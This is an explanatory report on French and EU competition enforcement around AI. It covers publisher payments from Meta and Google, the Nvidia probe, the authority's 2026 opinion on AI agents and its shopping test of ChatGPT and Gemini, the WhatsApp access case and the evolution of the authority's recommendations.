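In its next major step on related rights, the authority found on 8 July 2026 that Meta was causing "serious harm" to publishers and ordered it back to payment talks (Euronews, *French watchdog warns Meta over 'serious harm' to publishers*, 2026). Meta's earlier payment deals had expired. According to Clubic's *Droits voisins* (2026), Meta's main obligations are to negotiate in good faith, supply data, and leave its display of press content unchanged in the meantime. The authority had placed the same kinds of obligation on Google. The measures against Meta are interim, so the authority has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law. Gide (2026), the law firm for DVP, which manages publishers' related rights, announced on 29 October that it had obtained confirmation of the measures.

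Two weeks after the Meta ruling, Google launched AI Overviews in France. The feature puts an AI-written summary above the search links, so readers may get the news without visiting the site that reported it. In August, Apig asked the authority to make Google respect its 2022 commitments (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026), with the aim of making Google pay for the summaries (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). By 5 December, the authority had announced no ruling on the complaint and no further decision on whether Google was keeping its commitments.

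Apig has an easier argument than publishers had over Bard, because AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, which the commitments clearly cover. The fifth commitment also allows Google to improve its services only if the changes do not harm publishers' interests in connection with their negotiations. But Google could reply that a newly written summary does not display a publisher's text, so Google owes nothing for the summary under the 2019 law. The authority would then struggle to avoid the question it left open in 2024.

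The European Commission has been investigating the same features as a possible breach of EU competition law since December 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). On 29 October 2026, five French trade bodies announced a complaint intended to add evidence from France. One of them, SEPM, had helped start the French case in 2019. The five object that publishers depend on Google for readers but have no effective control over its use of their articles to write answers that may replace a visit. They have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how many readers publishers have lost to the summaries.

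Here too, much depends on whether publishers can refuse. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*, which regulates how Google treats publishers in the UK, notes that Google said it was working on a specific opt-out from AI features in Search after the CMA began consulting on such rules. Google announced the opt-out in June 2026, when the CMA ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, due by 28 August. In *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, Stanciuc (2026) suggested that the answers might decide whether the opt-out is enough.

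Under EU rules, once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities can no longer apply the treaty's ban on abuse of dominance to the same conduct. The French authority may therefore have more room to enforce Google's existing promises than to start a new abuse case over AI Overviews.

### The Nvidia investigation

The authority has been investigating Nvidia for more than three years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, its investigators raided the company's French offices in September 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, which later led to a separate case on Nvidia. A raid allows investigators to collect evidence and does not mean a company has broken the law.

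The authority has not published details of its suspicions. Its 2024 opinion gives some idea of its concerns, above all developers' dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. But a company may lawfully sell chips that work best with its own software, so the investigators would need evidence of abuse, for example in Nvidia's contracts, prices or allocation of scarce chips.

On 9 July 2026, Umberto Berkani, the General Rapporteur, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation." He gave no date for a ruling. An investigation can end with a statement of objections, which formally charges a company, or with the authority dropping the case. No statement of objections was public by 5 December 2026.

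## What does the authority fear from AI agents, and what has come of its recommendations?

The authority fears that a few companies' AI agents will become the normal way to find and buy things online, and that these companies will decide which businesses customers see. It mostly recommends vigilance and better use of existing law. The European Commission was already acting on some of the same problems, most forcefully against Meta over WhatsApp. But by July 2026 the Commission had not brought the cloud marketplaces for AI models under the DMA, a step the authority had asked it to consider in 2024.

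Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) analyses the AI products people use, whereas the 2024 opinion dealt mainly with training models. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026 and received about 40 contributions. In June it heard Google, OpenAI, the online shop Cdiscount and the travel search site Skyscanner, among others. As in 2024, much of the evidence comes from unnamed companies with something to gain. The authority uses "AI agent" broadly, for both chatbots that only answer questions and systems that carry out tasks. The opinion does not cover the relationship between agents and search engines.

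### A market with three leaders

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence took this figure from an article on the French news site 01net, which cited the data company Sensor Tower, but the authority did not say what Sensor Tower had counted. In its press release, *AI agents*, it wrote that a handful of companies have "the vast majority of users", so the figure may be a share of users, which could differ considerably from a share of revenue. For France, the authority cited an audience of 21.6 million for ChatGPT in September 2025, the largest of any AI agent in the country.

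The order among the three is changing. 01net reported in a headline that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time. Google's Gemini passed 900 million monthly users in May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier. The three leaders may therefore be competing hard with each other, but a fourth company may still be unable to catch up.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

A company can launch an agent without training a model. It can pay to use another developer's model through an API, which lets one program use another, or run an open-weight model itself. Amazon's model marketplace offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple use other developers' models in some of their products.

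But a company that rents a model depends on its supplier, which can raise the price or change the model and may also be a competitor. Governments can interfere too. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later. Open-weight models carry less of these risks, but the Autorité de la concurrence doubted that they would always be good enough to compete.

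Finding users is even harder. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners have. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. A built-in assistant can be convenient because it can work directly with the user's files. Rivals can often connect to the same software, but companies told the authority that rivals get less access. A distribution deal doesn't always solve the problem. Apple agreed in 2024 to build ChatGPT into Siri, but OpenAI was reportedly disappointed by how little iPhone users saw of it.

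More users also give a developer more data, which helps it improve its agent and attract more people. Google has a further advantage because its search engine already finds and ranks fresh information. Getting data is a smaller obstacle for specialised agents, such as those that work mainly with a business customer's own documents.

Growth is also expensive because, as use rises, the total cost of inference can far exceed that of training. A task with many steps may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, as an ordinary request. The consultancy EY put the cost of one answer at 4 US cents in 2023 and that of one complex agent task at $1.20 in 2026. Because these are different services, the gap reflects the extra computing that agents need rather than a rise in prices.

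Many people use several agents, which is easy because the basic versions are free. The authority accepts that this limits lock-in. But an agent with a record of past conversations can give better answers, and a user who leaves loses that record. Anthropic promoted a partial remedy in March 2026. The user gives the old agent a ready-made request for a summary of what it has stored about them, then copies the answer into Claude. Google later added a similar tool to Gemini. However, a rival developer could block such requests, and the tools don't help people who want to keep using two agents. To switch, businesses may also have to retrain staff and wait for long contracts to end.

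OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite all this, OpenAI by being first and Anthropic partly by selling through other companies' software and clouds. The authority also saw no direct network effects, since ChatGPT does not become more useful to one person because others use it. This makes a single winner less likely than in social media. Advertisers and app developers could still create an indirect effect, because they prefer the agent with the most users, and their money and services then attract more users to it.

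### What could go wrong in one purchase

The Autorité de la concurrence thinks that AI agents may soon be able to complete purchases for their users, and that the market could then change quickly. In July 2026, no agent on the French market could do this. A shopper who wants a quiet washing machine for less than €500 might look through ten links and visit three shops if she uses a search engine. If she asks an AI agent, it searches the web, suggests a few machines and sends her to a shop's website to pay.

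The shop would lose contact with its customer. On its own website, it can see which machines she looks at and use this to suggest others or adjust its range. If she compares machines inside the agent, the agent's developer gets that information instead. If she also pays there, she may never visit the shop's site.

Agents so far account for less than 5% of traffic to shopping sites in France, and the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030, according to estimates by some of the companies that answered the consultation. The authority did not explain how the companies made these estimates. By comparison, 48% of visits to shopping sites in early 2024 were direct and 39% came from unpaid search results. The authority noted that search engines and price comparison sites also came between shops and their customers, and that the shops still have plenty of direct visitors.

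The agent also usually shows only a few machines, perhaps three, unless the customer asks for more. A short list may suit her, and a small shop with the right machine may have a better chance of appearing than in a search engine. But many shops told the authority that they don't understand how agents choose. They are adding structured data and fuller descriptions to their product pages so that software can read them. According to the software company Mirakl, fewer than 1% of product pages in France let an agent recommend a product reliably, though Mirakl published this figure while launching a product to fix the problem.

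The agent's owner may also have an interest in the answer. It could favour machines from its own shop or from a partner, while the customer takes the list for neutral advice. OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, says they do not affect the answers. The authority received no similar assurance about partnerships. EU rules require platforms to label advertising clearly, but one format under test lets users click on an advertisement and chat with the advertiser, whom they might then mistake for part of the agent.

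A large shop can also shut agents out. Amazon has blocked agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity, an American AI search company, while developing its own shopping agent. Amazon says agents must identify themselves so that it can protect customers' data, but Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising income. A US court sided with Amazon in March 2026, but the order against Perplexity was on hold in July pending an appeal. If outside agents cannot search Amazon, their users may get comparisons that leave out one of the largest shops.

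The agent and the shop need a common technical standard to complete the purchase. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched one in September 2025, and Google launched another with several retailers and payment companies in January 2026. Open standards help small shops by removing the need for a separate connection to each agent, but a dominant company that controlled the standard could set the terms for everyone. That danger still looks distant, as a scan of more than 3 million websites in May 2026 found Google's standard on only 26, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. Companies also told the authority that agents that negotiate prices might eventually make collusion easier.

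### The authority's shopping test

The authority ran its own test between 20 and 30 May 2026. It put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, with web search switched on. Of these, 350 were about buying electronics or household appliances, or booking hotels or transport. The other 200 were follow-up questions that asked for specific offers, with prices, for electronics and appliances. The authority recorded the answers and which websites each agent consulted and cited, and it published the data and code.

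ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of the initial questions but cited it in only 1% of its answers, according to PPC Land. Gemini's most frequent source for those questions was YouTube, at 19%. When asked for specific offers, Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo 87% of the time and Cdiscount 62.5%. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, so it used more English-language sources. Both cited a wider range of sites for hotels than for transport. Across 50 hotel questions, ChatGPT cited 152 different sites and Gemini 276, compared with 42 and 112 across 100 transport questions.

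In the washing machine example, comments on Reddit might influence ChatGPT's recommendation without the customer or the shop knowing. This gives some independent support to the shops' complaint that agents' choices are hard to understand. The test does not show favouritism, or whether the recommendations were good. Google owns YouTube and OpenAI has a content deal with Reddit, but the agents may use both sites because they have many product reviews.

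The authority says the results are not statistically significant. They cover two products over eleven days, and people using the ordinary apps may get different answers because an agent there can draw on their past conversations.

### WhatsApp and the case for leaving integration alone

The Commission's case against Meta concerns the exclusion of rival AI agents from WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that excluded companies whose main product is an AI assistant. From January 2026 the terms left Meta AI as the only general assistant on the service. Meta argued that WhatsApp's business service was meant for companies talking to their customers, and that supporting chatbots would take substantial resources.

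In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the Commission opened its own case. Meta then replaced the ban with fees, but in April 2026 the Commission considered that these had much the same effect. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta, as an interim measure, to restore rivals' access at least until the investigation ends.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, had used Meta to argue the opposite in its response to the French consultation. It asked the authority not to presume that building an agent into an existing product harms competition. Meta AI had less than 1% of the chatbot market in January 2026, despite WhatsApp's huge audience. ChatGPT led without such a platform, though its share of traffic, about 86% in the year to March 2025, had since fallen to about 65%. ICLE concluded that leadership could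 change quickly and that intervening too early might distort competition. It also cited the American judge Amit Mehta, who refused to ban Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, on the grounds that competitors promote their own AI in the same way.

The authority accepts much of this. It wrote that integration can benefit users, and that the risk arises when a company builds an agent into a product whose market it dominates. Even then, whether integration is a problem depends on the facts of each case.

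ICLE's figures are good evidence that a prominent place in a popular app does not guarantee success, but weaker evidence that excluding rivals is harmless. ICLE itself noted that some smaller assistants affected by Meta's terms, such as Luzia and Zapia, have no distribution channel of their own. It also linked ChatGPT's decline to competition from Gemini, which is backed by Google's products. A leading assistant can evidently decline quickly, but a newcomer without a platform may still struggle to benefit.

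ICLE argues more convincingly that the DMA covers AI features inside a gatekeeper's designated services but may not cover a stand-alone agent such as ChatGPT, however large it becomes. The authority's request about model marketplaces would not close this gap, because it concerns the cloud companies that run them. Still, ICLE did not want the Commission to extend the rules, because it thought the market was too unsettled. In April 2026 the Commission said it would look closely at whether to designate some AI services, such as virtual assistants.

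### From ten proposals to six recommendations

The authority made ten proposals in 2024 and six recommendations in 2026. The later list focuses more on users and the connections between services, and less on training inputs.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model marketplaces | The Commission should consider designating them under the DMA | The same, with fair access and visibility for developers |
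| Partnerships | Large companies should disclose more about minority investments | Competition authorities should be especially vigilant |
| Regulation | Use existing law; the AI Act should neither burden small developers nor be open to misuse by large ones | Use existing law, then guidelines; make any new law at EU level |
| Computing power | Invest in public supercomputers and open them to companies for a fee | No separate recommendation |
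| Data | Pay rights holders fairly and give developers access | Let users take their data from one agent to another |
| Connections between services | No separate proposal | Let rival agents work with large companies' services; keep shopping standards open |
| Users' choices | No separate proposal | Inform users better and study agents technically |

The request about marketplaces matters because cloud companies could display their own models most prominently there. When the Autorité de la concurrence repeated the request in July 2026, the Commission had not designated any AI service under the DMA but was still investigating how the law should apply to cloud computing.

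The Commission had done more about Google. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to spell out what the DMA requires of the company. They cover rival AI services' access to the Android features that Google's own services use, and the search data that Google must share. In April the Commission proposed to include AI chatbots among the recipients of that data. These measures could reduce two of the advantages described in the opinion, default placement and search data. Both the proceedings and the WhatsApp case began before the opinion came out, so they did not result from it. The authority did recommend a similar approach to deal quickly with new problems, with regulators working out detailed rules with the companies concerned.

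The 2024 warning about the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is still relevant. In the 2026 consultation, several companies said that the cost of complying with the many EU digital rules favours large companies, which can absorb it more easily. The Autorité de la concurrence reported that most respondents nevertheless wanted the rules to stay stable, and added that new rules would take too long to write for such a fast-moving market.

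The EU launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. This follows the direction of the 2024 proposals on computing power, although new centres do not by themselves give start-ups affordable access.

On payment for data, the French Senate passed a bill in April 2026 that would help authors and publishers prove that an AI developer had used their work. If the evidence made this plausible, the law would presume it and the developer would have to disprove it. The National Assembly was due to examine the bill before the end of the year. On partnerships, France's merger reform of September 2026 left the test of control unchanged.

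### The G7 summits

In 2024 the authority also called for international coordination, which Cœuré has pursued through the G7 competition summits. In Rome in October 2024, the G7 authorities and policymakers agreed a joint statement on AI. They warned that a few companies could control AI's key inputs, that partnerships could weaken competition and that algorithms could help companies collude. They also agreed on principles such as fair access, choice and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together). The statement is not binding, so each authority still has to act under its own law. The French authority co-hosted the summit in Paris on 4 December 2026, which again focused on AI's key inputs.
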